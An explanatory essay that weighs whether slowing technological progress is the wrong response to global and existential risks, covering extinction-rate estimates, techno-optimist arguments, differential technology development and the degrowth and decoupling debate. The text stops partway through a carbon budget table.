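# Is slowing technological progress the wrong response to global risks?

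## The question and the argument it tests

The United States built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and dropping atomic bombs on two Japanese cities helped end the fighting. The arsenals that followed gave governments the means to destroy civilization, and that danger remains eighty years later. Most other dangers on that scale also come from technology, and some people conclude that technological progress should slow down. Others reply that people have always dealt with technology's problems with more technology, and that slowing down would therefore leave the world stuck with the dangers it already has. Who is right depends partly on history and partly on what people propose to slow.

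### What counts as a global risk

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) defines a global risk as the possibility of an event or condition that would harm a significant share of the world's GDP, population or natural resources. This includes anything from a deep world recession to a nuclear war. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) distinguished the risks humanity could recover from and those it could not. He called a global risk "endurable" if people could repair the damage or find ways to live with it. He gave the thinning of the ozone layer as an example, and classed even a world war with conventional weapons as endurable. He called a risk existential if the bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently destroy most of its potential.

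The second half of that definition matters for any proposal to slow down. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) counted permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, in which humanity survives but never comes near the productivity and control over nature that it could have reached. By that standard, a permanent end to progress would itself be a catastrophe, however safe it made people, but a slowdown of a few decades would not. Someone who sees little value in what a very advanced civilization might do with its powers need not accept this standard.

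The argument that most existential risk is now technological starts from an estimate of how small the natural risk is. There are no past human extinctions to count, so Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, worked from how long humans have survived. If nature has a constant chance μ of ending the species in any year, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). The genus *Homo* has lasted about 2 million years. At any rate above 1 in 870,000 a year, it would have had less than a one-in-ten chance of lasting that long, so the true rate is probably lower. The same reasoning applied to the 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens* gives a bound of 1 in 87,000. A much stricter test, which rules out only rates that would give *Homo sapiens* less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving that long, gives 1 in 14,000, and Snyder-Beattie and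 colleagues treat that bound as nearly certain.

Only survivors can make this estimate, so a long record of survival might reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this effect in four ways. In the simplest model, it loosens the bounds by less than a factor of two. It would seriously weaken them only if intelligent observers needed a very long and almost fixed time to appear, which they find implausible. They also compared their bounds with extinction rates for other species. The highest fossil estimate they cite for mammals, 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, is about 1 in 560,000 a year. That is somewhat above the headline figure of 1 in 870,000 but far below the near-certain bound. It therefore seems safer to treat 1 in 870,000 as the right order of magnitude than as a strict upper limit.

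There is no comparable track record for nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens, and the bound covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. The limited evidence available points to much higher numbers. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that even if only one nuclear war in a thousand would end in extinction, the risk in 1962 was more than 250 times their 1-in-870,000 figure. Bostrom reported that people who had examined the question typically put total existential risk at 10 to 20 per cent for this century, roughly a thousand times the natural rate of about 1 in 8,700 per century. These estimates are guesses and include outcomes short of extinction, but even if they were a hundred times too high, technology would still be the greater danger.

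Technology's role in endurable global risks is more mixed, since pandemics and large eruptions can happen without it. It can still make such risks worse, as when air travel spreads a disease that would once have stayed local.

### The argument against slowing

Written out in steps, the case against slowing is this:

1. Today's global risks come mostly from technology.
2. Further technology ended the past harms of technology.
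3. People cannot unlearn the dangers that already exist, and billions of them depend on modern production.
4. Slowing would delay cures at least as much as it would delay new dangers.

Therefore slowing technological progress is the wrong response to global risks.

Most people accept that the risks are technological (premise 1). Optimists rely mostly on the claim about past cures (premise 2). The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen stated it very boldly in a 2023 manifesto for his firm, a16z, claiming that more technology can solve any material problem, whether nature or technology caused it. But not all of his examples are relevant to the premise. He cites starvation, which people addressed with the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield crops in the mid-twentieth century. Hunger is much older than modern technology, so this example shows that inventions can solve problems, which few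 people dispute. Supporting premise 2 requires cases in which technology caused the problem, such as leaded petrol, which the last country banned only in 2021, a century after its invention.

Premise 3 has two parts. The first is that a government can dismantle its warheads, but physicists will still know how to build them. It isn't clear that forgetting would help, either. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly danger may well have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and dirty industrializations again, and with enough repetitions, one would presumably end in catastrophe. The second part concerns food and other necessities. Artificial fertilizer is the clearest example. The Consilience Project, which publishes essays on threats to civilization and is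 critical of the usual story of progress, acknowledges that fertilizer greatly increased how much food the world could produce and therefore how many people it could support.

The argument depends most on its last premise, about delay. Suppose that a technique for engineering dangerous viruses will arrive in ten years and a broad vaccine against them in twenty. The world is then exposed for ten years. If all research runs at half speed, the technique arrives in year twenty and the vaccine in year forty, so the exposure starts later but lasts twenty years. Dangers that already exist, which, by premise 3, cannot be unlearned, also last longer.

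### The same history, read the other way

Critics of technological optimism usually grant that modern technology has improved living conditions. According to Oxford University Press' *A Critical Attitude to Technology*, they doubt that its side effects can be cured by technological fixes, meaning technical remedies that leave behaviour and institutions unchanged. They can draw on much the same history as the optimists.

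The Consilience Project traces climate change, the threat of nuclear war and the loss of species to people's attempts to solve other problems. Builders welcomed asbestos because it resists fire, and it still causes about 255,000 excess deaths a year. Doctors prescribed thalidomide for morning sickness, and thousands of babies died or were born with severe deformities. On this view, any solution could cause new harm, and faster innovation means more harms are under way before anyone notices them. But a list of inventions picked for their notoriety cannot show how often inventions go wrong.

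The optimists' list is also selective, because it leaves out the failures. Agar, Whatley and Weijers (2024), in *How to Think about Progress*, point out that people remember the eradication of smallpox and the moon landing but forget the promises that failed. In the early 1970s, for example, cancer researchers were so confident in the new chemotherapies that they expected to defeat cancer within five years. Anyone who infers from past cures that future cures will come has to count those failures too.

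It is also unclear whether technology or institutions produced the good record of the past. Gabe and Shimi (2026), in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, argue that each new technology begins with a destructive shock, because destroying is easier than building, and that laws, norms and treaties have then absorbed the shock. Their main example is that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war in the eighty years since Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which they attribute to institutions rather than to further inventions. They believe that technology now moves faster than institutions can adapt. If they are right about the cause, the good record of the past supports giving institutions more time. But the nuclear case does not settle the cause, because the arsenals themselves may have deterred states from using them. A defender of premise 2 could count that deterrence as a technological remedy.

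Shanal Otchere (2026), in *The green transition is seen as a path forward*, reports a debate over whether a "solar revolution" can solve a crisis that critics of economic growth trace further back, to ecological overshoot, meaning that people use more than the Earth can renew. These critics see solar panels as a technological fix that doesn't address the cause. *Growth mania is fueling dangerous advances in AI* (Otchere, 2026) extends the diagnosis to artificial intelligence.

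Even if premise 2 is true of the past, there is reason to hesitate before applying it to global risks. Bocconi University's *Is Technology our Enemy?* points out that countries may fail to act together against a global harm even when a fix exists, and that the fix is likely to cost far more. Existential risks add a harder difficulty. As Bostrom observed, people learned to manage danger by trial and error, from fires, epidemics and wars that happened many times. Every past cure was for a harm that left somebody alive to find the cure, so past cures are good evidence about endurable risks but weak evidence about existential ones.

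### Three things "slowing" can mean

The conclusion of the numbered argument speaks of slowing in general, and people who favour restraint often have something narrower in mind.

Across-the-board slowing slows progress in all technologies, both dangerous and protective. Targeted slowing delays, pauses or bans one technology while the rest continue. Artificial intelligence is the current example of a target. Down To Earth's *The AI Slowdown debate is back* (2026) describes how new safety tests have revived calls to slow the development of the most advanced AI systems.

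Differential technological development changes the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. Anders Sandberg argues in *Differential Technology Development* that there was no obvious reason vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and that if they had come before, they could have prevented the great epidemics in the New World. Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, suggest both delaying or halting technologies that increase risk and advancing those that reduce it, so this approach can include some targeted slowing.

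The invented example of the virus technique and the vaccine shows how much the choice matters:

| Intervention | Technique arrives | Vaccine arrives | Years exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 10 | Year 20 | 10 |
| All research at half speed | Year 20 | Year 40 | 20 |
| Only the technique delayed, by ten years | Year 20 | Year 20 | 0 |
| Only the vaccine sped up, by seven years | Year 10 | Year 13 | 3 |

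Premise 4 holds in the second row and fails in the last two, so an argument that refutes across-the-board slowing may not refute the other two. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who give a formal defence of faster progress, acknowledge this limit in their own result, which applies to a balanced acceleration of everything that affects the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time. They allow that supporting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding or slowing all research would.

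The table rests on two contested assumptions. The first is that danger builds up with years of exposure. Some of it may instead come from the act of introducing a technology, and a slower introduction might be more careful. The second is that the vaccine doesn't depend on the dangerous technique. If vaccine researchers need that technique, delaying it by ten years also delays the vaccine by ten years, to year thirty. The exposure then lasts ten years, the same as it would have without the delay.

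### Where the five views stand

Five views dominate the dispute, and they part at different premises.

- People who regard more technology as the only cure accept all four premises, and the conclusion with them.
- Advocates of degrowth, a planned reduction of energy and material use in rich countries, agree that the risks are technological (1) but deny that technology cured its own past harms (2) and that people need production on its present scale in order to live well (3).
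- Those who would slow single dangerous technologies can grant the first three premises, and deny that cures must wait as long as dangers (4) when the delay falls on one technology alone.
- Those who would put protective technologies first rely on the power of technology to supply cures (2), and deny that cures and dangers have to keep the same pace (4).
- Those who think technologies too intertwined to steer separately accept that delay hits cures and dangers together (4) even for a single technology, but they need not trust in further inventions (2): the mathematician John von Neumann, whom Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, quotes at length, thought in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lay too close together to separate, and expected no "novel cure-all".

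## The view that only more technology can solve technology's problems

Some arguments for the view that only more technology can cure technology's harms concern how people find solutions, and others concern what happens to societies that stop looking for them. Most are good arguments against stopping progress, but few show that nothing should slow down.

Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, bases his argument mainly on economic growth. An economy can grow by adding people, using more natural resources or improving its technology. He thinks that rich countries are losing population and that natural resources have sharp limits, which leaves technology as "the only perpetual source of growth". Without growth, he believes, people fight over a fixed amount of wealth until their society decays and collapses, so on his account slowing down is itself a danger. He also rejects the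 precautionary principle, which is roughly the rule that people should hold off on an activity that might do serious harm until they have good evidence that it is safe. He thinks this rule would have prevented nearly all progress since people first harnessed fire.

His boldest claim, that more technology can solve any problem, covers only "material" problems. Smallpox was a material problem, but nuclear war is only partly one, because the warheads are objects while the danger comes from what governments might decide to do with them. Someone could therefore accept his claim about material problems and still doubt that any invention will prevent a war.

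### Problems that nobody has foreseen

The physicist David Deutsch gives the view a philosophical basis in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). In a passage that Eliason quotes in notes on the book, Deutsch argues that every physical change is either forbidden by the laws of nature or "achievable, given the right knowledge". If a change stayed out of reach whatever people knew, that would be a regularity of nature, and so a law. Deutsch concludes that people will always face problems, but that all problems are "soluble", meaning that the right knowledge would solve them.

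A society that stops creating knowledge gives up this protection. According to *The beginning of infinity optimism* (2017), an essay on the book, Deutsch thinks a pessimistic civilization treats untested behaviour as immoral because it overlooks the chance that the benefits will outweigh the risks. Such a society becomes static, able to deal with the dangers its traditions cover but helpless against a new disease or a change in the climate. *The Beginning of Infinity*, a review in Times Higher Education, reports that he counts Easter Island as such a closed society. He blames its fall on the islanders' failure to solve new problems rather than on the resources they used up. The example is shaky because archaeologists dispute whether the island's society collapsed in the way he describes.

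The argument about static societies is strong against a permanent halt. It is much weaker against a slowdown, because a society that invented at half its present speed would still invent far faster than almost any society in history. It is weaker still against delaying one technology, because people would remain free to create knowledge everywhere else.

Another difficulty is that Deutsch's principle applies to harmful changes as well as useful ones. If the laws of nature allow somebody to make a devastating pathogen in a garage, then that is achievable with the right knowledge. Nielsen calls such discoveries "recipes for ruin", meaning simple, cheap instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today, but he expects people to discover some eventually if research continues under present institutions, a judgement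 he does not argue for in detail. He also thinks that some recipes could be extremely hard to defend against, whatever else people have invented. Bostrom pictures this possibility as a black ball in an urn of inventions. Deutsch's principle does not rule it out, because the laws of nature may make an adequate defence impossible.

*Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century* agrees with much of the optimists' case, but argues that technology became so powerful over the last century that plain techno-optimism is out of date.

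### Scarcity and substitutes

In *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), the economist Julian Simon argued that when a natural resource becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives people a reason to find new deposits, use less of it or invent a substitute. Danaher, in *Techno-Optimism*, describes the general idea that growth depends on ideas rather than on any particular resource, and that ideas are in principle unlimited. Simon's "ultimate resource" is people, because they have the ideas. Andreessen follows Simon in this and thinks the world's population could easily grow to 50 billion.

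Drinks cans show how far people can economize on a material. According to figures Danaher cites, an aluminium can weighed 85 grams in the 1950s and 12.75 grams by 2011. The total aluminium used in cans can still rise if people buy enough of them.

Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute to promote the study of progress, extends this reasoning from materials to problems in general. In *Problem-solving is fundamental to human nature*, he observes that each technology improves quickly and then levels off. Growth continued because engineers moved from water wheels to steam engines, then to internal combustion engines and gas turbines. He acknowledges that expecting growth to continue means betting on solutions nobody has found yet. He thinks the bet is reasonable because people have won it so often, in fields as different as navigation, farming and medicine.

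He also argues that there should be solutions to find. Chemists estimate that more than 10^60 small molecules are possible, while the large databases list about 10^8. Nobody could test them all, but a small change to a useful molecule often gives another useful one, and chemists can work out why. This makes their search far more efficient than testing molecules at random. However, the untested molecules presumably include new poisons as well as new medicines, and the same understanding helps people find both.

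Simon's argument is also limited because it depends on prices. The price of copper rises long before copper runs out, so miners and inventors get a warning and a reward. No price rises as an engineered pandemic comes closer, and a company that prevented one could not charge most of the people it saved. Governments can create a reward, such as by promising to buy vaccines in advance, but then the search for a solution starts with a political decision instead of a price rise. Simon therefore gives good reason to doubt that the world will run out of materials, but much less reason to expect timely protection against a catastrophe.

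### Depending on what already exists

The argument from dependence is that billions of people need modern farming and medicine to stay alive. That is a decisive objection to giving up these technologies, but slowing research doesn't take them away. The objection applies to slowing research only if people need new inventions just to keep what they already have.

Some problems do require new technology. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, so doctors will need new drugs to keep curing the same infections. Crawford points out that every oil field eventually declines, and that producers have kept up supply by finding new fields or inventing new techniques. A country that wants to stop burning fossil fuels also needs something to replace them. Dependence on technology is therefore a good reason to continue research in medicine, farming and energy. It gives almost no reason to hurry research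 into making viruses more contagious, because people don't depend on that research for necessities such as food.

### Changing the device instead of the behaviour

According to Johnston's *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (2018), the term "technological fix" was coined in 1965 by Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Weinberg recommended such fixes, though critics often use the term as a reproach.

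Weinberg (1966), in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, started from the number of people who have to cooperate. A social problem exists because many people each behave in a way that harms society, and a reformer has to persuade most of them to change. A technical project requires far fewer decisions. Once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, it was comparatively simple to organize the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. So if engineers can make a device that renders the old behaviour harmless, changing the device will usually be quicker than changing the behaviour. He gave these examples:

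| Problem | Changing behaviour | Changing the device |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted population growth | Persuade women to take a pill every day | Persuade them once to accept an intrauterine device |
| Deaths on the road | Teach people to drive carefully | Build cars that protect people in a crash |
| Water shortages | Persuade people to use less | Remove the salt from seawater |
| War | Persuade people to be peaceful | Build a bomb that makes a large war suicidal |

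The safer car is a convincing example, since it protects even drivers who ignore advice. Weinberg was too hopeful about water. He expected huge nuclear desalination plants on many dry coasts within ten to twenty years, and eventually water cheap enough for farming. Many dry coasts now have desalination plants, but hardly any run on nuclear power.

War is the example most relevant to global risks. Weinberg thought that the hydrogen bomb might be the nearest thing to a quick technological fix for war, because leaders would need far more provocation to start one. If he was right, the bomb made large wars less frequent but the worst possible war much more destructive, replacing a harm that humanity had survived many times with a rarer one that it might not survive. Weinberg admitted that the resulting peace was fragile and proposed another fix, civil defence, to reduce the advantage of attacking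 first.

He also conceded that technological fixes in general tend to be "incomplete and metastable", meaning that they hold only until something disturbs them, and that they often replace one social problem with another. He concluded that technology would never replace social engineering, his name for laws, education and other ways of changing how people behave, but that it would give reformers more options and more time.

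### Crawford's more cautious version

Crawford concedes more than Andreessen does in *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*. The essay is part of his *Techno-Humanist Manifesto* series. According to The Roots of Progress' *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto, wrapup and publishing announcement*, he completed the series in October 2025, and MIT Press will publish it as a book, which he expects in early 2027. Crawford accepts that technology probably creates risk by default. People who pursue more power or speed may create danger as a side effect, and they get safety when they make it a goal. He still thinks slowing all progress would be a mistake, because most risky technologies are also very valuable and people should want safe versions of them.

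He calls his position "solutionism" and rejects "techno-solutionism", the belief that every problem has a technological solution. Roads, for example, became safer through seat belts and air bags, but also through driving licences and campaigns against drunk driving.

His history of electrical fires shows what he means. People expected electric light to be safer than open flames, but at first it caused more fires. By the early 1890s, insurers had traced the fires to exposed wiring and badly made appliances. They sponsored an organization, Underwriters' Laboratories, that stretched and soaked wires, inspected factories and tested how products withstood misuse. One cheap toaster caught fire within six minutes. By 1923 the organization had tested more than 35,000 types of electrical appliance. Nobody had to hold back electricity as a whole, but the solution came only after the fires and depended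 on standards and inspections as much as on invention.

Making medicines safer required delaying their sale for testing. In 1937 a toxic medicine killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year a law required companies to test drugs for safety before selling them. The law did not specify how many animals to use or how long to watch them, and scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration spent about two decades working this out. Crawford grants that testing makes new drugs arrive later, but denies that it slowed progress, because he measures progress by people's health.

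This is a sensible way to measure progress, but it brings Crawford closer to the people he disagrees with. If a delay that makes drugs safer counts as progress, so might a delay that makes another dangerous technology safer. Crawford praises one such delay. Biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments until they could agree on precautions, which they did at the Asilomar conference in 1975. His dispute with those who would slow particular technologies is therefore mostly about which ones to slow and for how long.

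Andreessen leaves less room for this. He writes that any slowing of artificial intelligence will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Some people would die because of delay, but drug testing also keeps good medicines from dying patients, and few people would abolish it for that reason.

### Whether technology is enough

Much of the dispute comes from running together three claims:

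- **Technology is necessary.** People cannot cure the harm without it.
- **Technology is sufficient.** Once people have the right technology, they need nothing else to cure the harm.
- **Nothing should be slowed.** Delaying any technology makes matters worse.

The first claim does not imply the second, and the second does not imply the third. A car needs fuel, but fuel alone will not make it run, and needing fuel is no reason to drive as fast as possible.

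More technology is often necessary to solve technology's problems, but not always. Taking thalidomide off the market stopped it from causing more birth defects without any new invention.

The claim that technology is sufficient is much harder to defend. Danaher attributes it to "strong" techno-optimism and rejects it because inventions do not appear without people and institutions to produce them, and because people can use many of them for harm. A society therefore needs a way to choose among ideas as well as produce them. Markets favour what is profitable and voting favours what is popular, which overlaps only roughly with what is good for humanity in the long run. Danaher concludes that material technology and institutions are both necessary but neither is sufficient.

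The history of smog supports him. In 1954 the engineer Eugene Houdry demonstrated a small device that used catalysts to clean exhaust gases. As Crawford tells it, car companies began searching intensely for ways to cut emissions only after California and the federal government passed clean air laws in the 1960s. Their engineers then had to find metals that would survive heat, vibration and impurities in the exhaust. Catalytic converters became standard on new American cars in 1975, and an improved type followed in 1981. By the early 1980s, emissions of nitrogen oxides were 76 per cent below the level of the 1960s, and those of carbon monoxide and unburned fuel were 96 per cent below it. These cuts required both the laws and the engineers' work.

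Andreessen's own examples suggest that institutions matter as well as technology. He calls nuclear fission a "silver bullet" for clean energy and regrets that the United States never built the 1,000 plants that President Nixon proposed in 1973. By his account, then, the technology has existed for decades without solving the problem. He blames the precautionary principle and would presumably say that technology is enough as long as people allow it to work, but whether they allow it depends on institutions. He also cites the Aral Sea as proof that technologically stagnant societies ruin nature. The sea shrank because Soviet engineers diverted its rivers to irrigate crops, so the disaster had more to do with how the state used its technology than with a lack of it.

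Poverty raises the same difficulty. In *Scholars explain the ideology that says technology is the answer to every problem*, Avle and Hardy (2024) report from their own research that many schemes to promote high-tech business in poor communities in Ghana and the United States paid for impressive equipment but ignored the inequality that had kept people offline. They add that faith in technological fixes is convenient for people who profit from the technology industry. That is a reason to check the optimists' evidence carefully, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

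### Safeguards, and who should choose them

The journalist Matthew Yglesias takes the objection further in his newsletter, Slow Boring. He agrees that technological progress has done more than almost anything else to improve human life, but he argues that most technologies are useful only because people have built safeguards and ways of coordinating around them. Nuclear power is worth having partly because operators have to store the waste and people can't buy nuclear weapons. On this view, many of the successes that optimists credit to technology also depended on rules.

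An optimist can reply that rules also depend on technology. A government can more easily ban a product when people have an alternative, and Weinberg argued similarly that a technological fix can make an intractable social problem manageable. The bans on leaded petrol and on the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer are the usual test cases. Smog only partly fits this argument, because legislators demanded cleaner cars before any manufacturer had a converter that could meet the standard, and the demand helped to produce one by creating a market for it.

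Yglesias also criticizes the inference from "technology is good on the whole" to "every technology is good", which he calls the techno-optimist's fallacy. His counterexample is fentanyl, a synthetic opioid whose producers and dealers became much more efficient over about ten years. He doubts that even the most committed optimists in San Francisco are pleased about this. The example refutes the claim that nothing should be slowed, because it shows that some progress is bad, but it doesn't show that anyone can identify the bad technologies in advance.

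A reader of Slow Boring replied that Yglesias had misunderstood the optimists. In the reader's view, they can admit that some technologies are harmful, but they don't trust activists and officials to decide which ones. This is a better argument than the one Yglesias attacked, and his own account of nuclear power gives it some support. He thinks activists in the 1970s pushed regulation so far that nuclear plants became uneconomic, and that the world burned more fossil fuel as a result. However, distrust of officials doesn't rule out every kind of restraint, since at Asilomar the scientists doing the research chose which experiments to stop.

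Crawford suggests testing arguments against progress by restating each one as a claim that people cannot solve a particular problem. Fear of running out of a resource, for example, becomes the claim that nobody will find more of it or a substitute. The test works well against predictions of permanent decline, but it does not address the usual reason for delaying a single technology. Someone who would delay a dangerous virus technique accepts that a vaccine is possible but thinks it may come too late.

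## The degrowth view that rich economies should produce less

Advocates of degrowth doubt that new technology alone will repair the environmental damage that rich economies cause. They want those economies to use less energy and material, and they believe people there could live at least as well if they did. Most of their evidence concerns climate change and the loss of nature. Even if they are right about both, degrowth might do little about nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens.

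### What would shrink and what would grow

Two of the best-known advocates of degrowth are the anthropologist Jason Hickel and the ecological economist Giorgos Kallis. *A call for psychological and behavioural science on degrowth* (Krpan, Basso and colleagues, 2025), which they co-wrote, describes it as a "democratically planned reduction of unnecessary production and consumption". *Is green growth happening?* (Vogel and Hickel, 2023) proposes cutting back sports utility vehicles, air travel, industrial meat, fast fashion, weapons, cruises and private jets, while expanding public transport, insulation and renewable energy.

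The definition leaves open who decides what is unnecessary. Flights to see family abroad, for example, are a luxury to some people but not others. Economics Observatory's *Degrowth* notes that the economist Jeroen van den Bergh criticized the concept as ambiguous in 2011.

Degrowth also differs from a recession, in which production falls without a plan and people lose their jobs. In *Post-growth*, a review for The Lancet Planetary Health of research on living well without growth, Kallis, Hickel and colleagues (2025) treat lower GDP as a probable result of using fewer resources, not as a goal. They would protect people with shorter working hours, guaranteed jobs and free or cheap public services. No country has adopted such a programme, so the evidence on the whole package comes from models. In one model of Canada and another of France, these policies kept people in work without growth and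 cut emissions much further than continued growth did. Public debt rose, though not to levels that Kallis and colleagues consider unsustainable. These results assume that people would behave as the models' equations predict, and there has been no planned contraction to check them against.

The social critic Ivan Illich proposed an older test for choosing between technologies. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), he argued that a tool can help people up to a certain scale and then start to make them dependent on it. Once planners have built a city around cars, even people who would rather walk need one. In *Energy and Equity* (1974), he estimated that a typical American man spent 1,600 hours a year driving his car and earning the money to pay for it, in order to travel 7,500 miles, which is less than five miles an hour. The estimate ignores the better jobs and homes that a car lets people reach,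 but it explains why Illich preferred the bicycle, which is also a product of modern engineering.

Degrowth can be humane only if people can live well with less production than rich countries have now. Kallis and colleagues report that countries typically meet the first seven of the United Nations' development goals, which include ending hunger and providing good schooling, at a GDP of about $15,000 per person, far below that of the richest countries. One modelling study they cite calculated that 10 billion people could live decently on an amount of energy compatible with 1.5°C of warming. No country now achieves good social results within its fair share of the Earth's limits, although Costa Rica comes close. But Costa Ricans use vaccines and medicines developed in richer countries, so their example doesn't show that the whole world could stop at their level of income and still get new medicines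 as quickly.

### From running out to polluting

Much of this thinking goes back to *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which used a computer model to simulate population, industry, food, resources and pollution up to 2100. In the standard run, industry uses up its resources and collapses, and the food supply and population follow. Many economists replied, as Julian Simon did, that rising prices would lead people to find substitutes, and the fall in commodity prices in the 1980s seemed to prove them right.

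Another run assumed twice as many resources, and in it collapse came later and was caused by pollution. According to Kallis and colleagues, the world has followed this run most closely, though they warn that a good match for 1970 to 2020 doesn't mean a collapse is coming. The cause of collapse matters because Simon's answer works for copper but not for the atmosphere, since nobody pays more as carbon dioxide builds up unless a government makes them.

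### Why efficiency saves less than expected

Degrowth advocates make two main arguments against technological fixes. The first is that people use up part of what efficiency saves. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had made coal power cheaper, so British industry burned more coal.

Suppose that the drivers in a small country cover 100 million kilometres a year in cars that burn 10 litres of fuel per 100 kilometres. Engineers then halve the fuel that each car needs. Driving becomes cheaper, so people may drive more:

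| Case | Distance driven | Fuel burned | Share of the expected saving lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old cars | 100 million km | 10 million litres | – |
| New cars, same driving | 100 million km | 5 million litres | 0% |
| New cars, more driving | 140 million km | 7 million litres | 40% |
| New cars, far more driving | 220 million km | 11 million litres | 120% |

Economists call the lost share the rebound effect. When it exceeds 100 per cent, as in the last row, greater efficiency has increased total fuel use, which is known as the Jevons paradox. Drivers may also spend the money they save on something else that uses energy, such as a flight, so the rebound for a whole economy can be larger than the rebound for cars.

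Kallis and colleagues cite estimates that increased use cancels 78 to 101 per cent of the energy savings expected from greater efficiency in the United States, Britain and some other European countries. At 78 per cent, an improvement that should have saved 100 units of energy saves only 22. They also cite a study of 57 materials and products that found no evidence that efficiency had reduced the total amount of material people used.

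If these estimates are right, efficiency alone will save little energy, but this does not show that an economy has to shrink. The rebound is in energy use, and extra driving does much less damage to the climate if the cars run on solar power. A government can also prevent the rebound by capping the total amount of fuel, or by raising fuel tax as cars improve so that each kilometre costs as much as before. Kallis and colleagues discuss a cap on fossil fuels, but people who favour growth can support one too.

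### Fixes that leave new problems behind

The second argument is that a technological fix often creates another problem. Michael and Joyce Huesemann argue in *Techno-Fix* (2011) that harmful side effects are unavoidable, because everything in nature depends on other things and engineers cannot predict all the results of changing one part.

The history of coal smoke partly supports their argument. In the twentieth century, power companies built very tall chimneys to keep smoke away from nearby towns. The wind then carried the sulphur dioxide further, and it came down as acid rain on distant lakes and forests. Later fixes largely solved the problem, as governments limited sulphur emissions and power companies burned cleaner coal and installed equipment that removed the gas. Kallis and colleagues acknowledge that sulphur dioxide has fallen in rich countries, and they credit most of the fall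 to better policy. A list of side effects, like the Consilience Project's list of harmful inventions, doesn't show how often fixes end badly.

A stronger complaint is that people rely on technologies that barely exist. Many official scenarios combine economic growth with climate targets by assuming that future machines will remove huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air. According to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), new removal methods, not counting tree planting, now remove less carbon dioxide in a year than the world emits from fossil fuels in 30 minutes.

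### Whether economies can grow while emissions fall

In *A response to Jonathan Aldred* (2026), the degrowth economist Timothée Parrique recounts that The Guardian published articles within a few weeks of each other arguing that growth is no longer linked to carbon emissions and that growth is still heating the planet. Both claims can be true, because "decoupling" growth from emissions can mean several things. In relative decoupling, emissions rise more slowly than GDP. In absolute decoupling, emissions fall while GDP rises. Degrowth researchers add a stricter standard, that emissions must fall fast enough to meet a climate target.

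Vogel and Hickel applied that standard to 36 high-income countries between 2013 and 2019, a period chosen to avoid the financial crisis and the pandemic. They counted the emissions from making everything a country's people consumed, including imports, so a country could not improve its score by moving its factories abroad. In eleven countries, emissions fell while GDP grew every year.

They then worked out a carbon budget for each of the eleven. They took the carbon dioxide that humanity could still emit from 2020 with an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C, and gave each country a share in proportion to its population. The results were far apart:

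- On average, the eleven countries cut emissions by 1.6 per cent a year. To stay within their budgets, they needed to be cutting them by 30 per cent a year by 2025.
- At the rate they had achieved, they would take 223 years on average to cut emissions by 95 per cent, and would use 27 times their budgets along the way.
- With a looser limit of 1.7°C, they still needed to cut emissions more than eight times as fast by 2025.

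These figures are strong evidence that the eleven countries were cutting emissions too slowly, but weaker evidence that growth was the reason. In Britain, emissions per unit of GDP fell by 5.3 per cent a year and total emissions by 3.1 per cent, so the economy grew by a little over 2 per cent a year. If Britain had stopped growing and changed nothing else, its emissions would have fallen by 5.3 per cent a year. It needed to reach annual cuts of 16 per cent by 2025, so ending growth would have closed only about a sixth of the gap.

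Vogel and Hickel reject such calculations. They would cut the most polluting production first, so emissions per unit of GDP would fall faster as well. They cite a scenario in which 30 European countries reduce their energy demand by 55 per cent by 2050, with about half of the reduction coming from lower consumption. This is a fair reply, but it shifts the argument from the size of the economy to what it produces. They also concede that countries with very high emissions might exceed their budgets even with ambitious cuts in demand.

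Newer figures give more support to the case for growth. *10 Years Post-Paris* (2025), from ECIU, a British group that analyses energy and climate policy, counts 43 countries with absolute decoupling between 2015 and 2023, together producing 46 per cent of world GDP. The higher figure in ECIU's *92% of the global economy is decoupling emissions from growth* includes relative decoupling, so it covers many countries whose emissions are still rising. *Global carbon budget* (2026), from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reports that 40 economies grew in the decade to 2025 while their fossil emissions fell significantly, compared with 22 in the decade before. But those 40 produce only 26 per cent of the world's fossil emissions.

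The trend is not uniform. In 2025, emissions grew faster in advanced economies than in emerging ones for the first time since the 1990s, according to the IEA, the intergovernmental energy agency. The Global Carbon Project expects the world's fossil emissions to fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, partly because the conflict in Iran disrupted oil supplies. It concludes that clean energy is not yet growing fast enough for a lasting decline.

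How much this matters depends on the target. The first two columns of figures below come from CSIRO. The last is based on the fact that a budget lasts twice as long if emissions fall in a straight line to zero as it would if they stayed constant.

| Warming limit (even chance) | Carbon dioxide left | Years left at present emissions | Years to reach zero in a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 150 billion tonnes | Under 4 | 7 |
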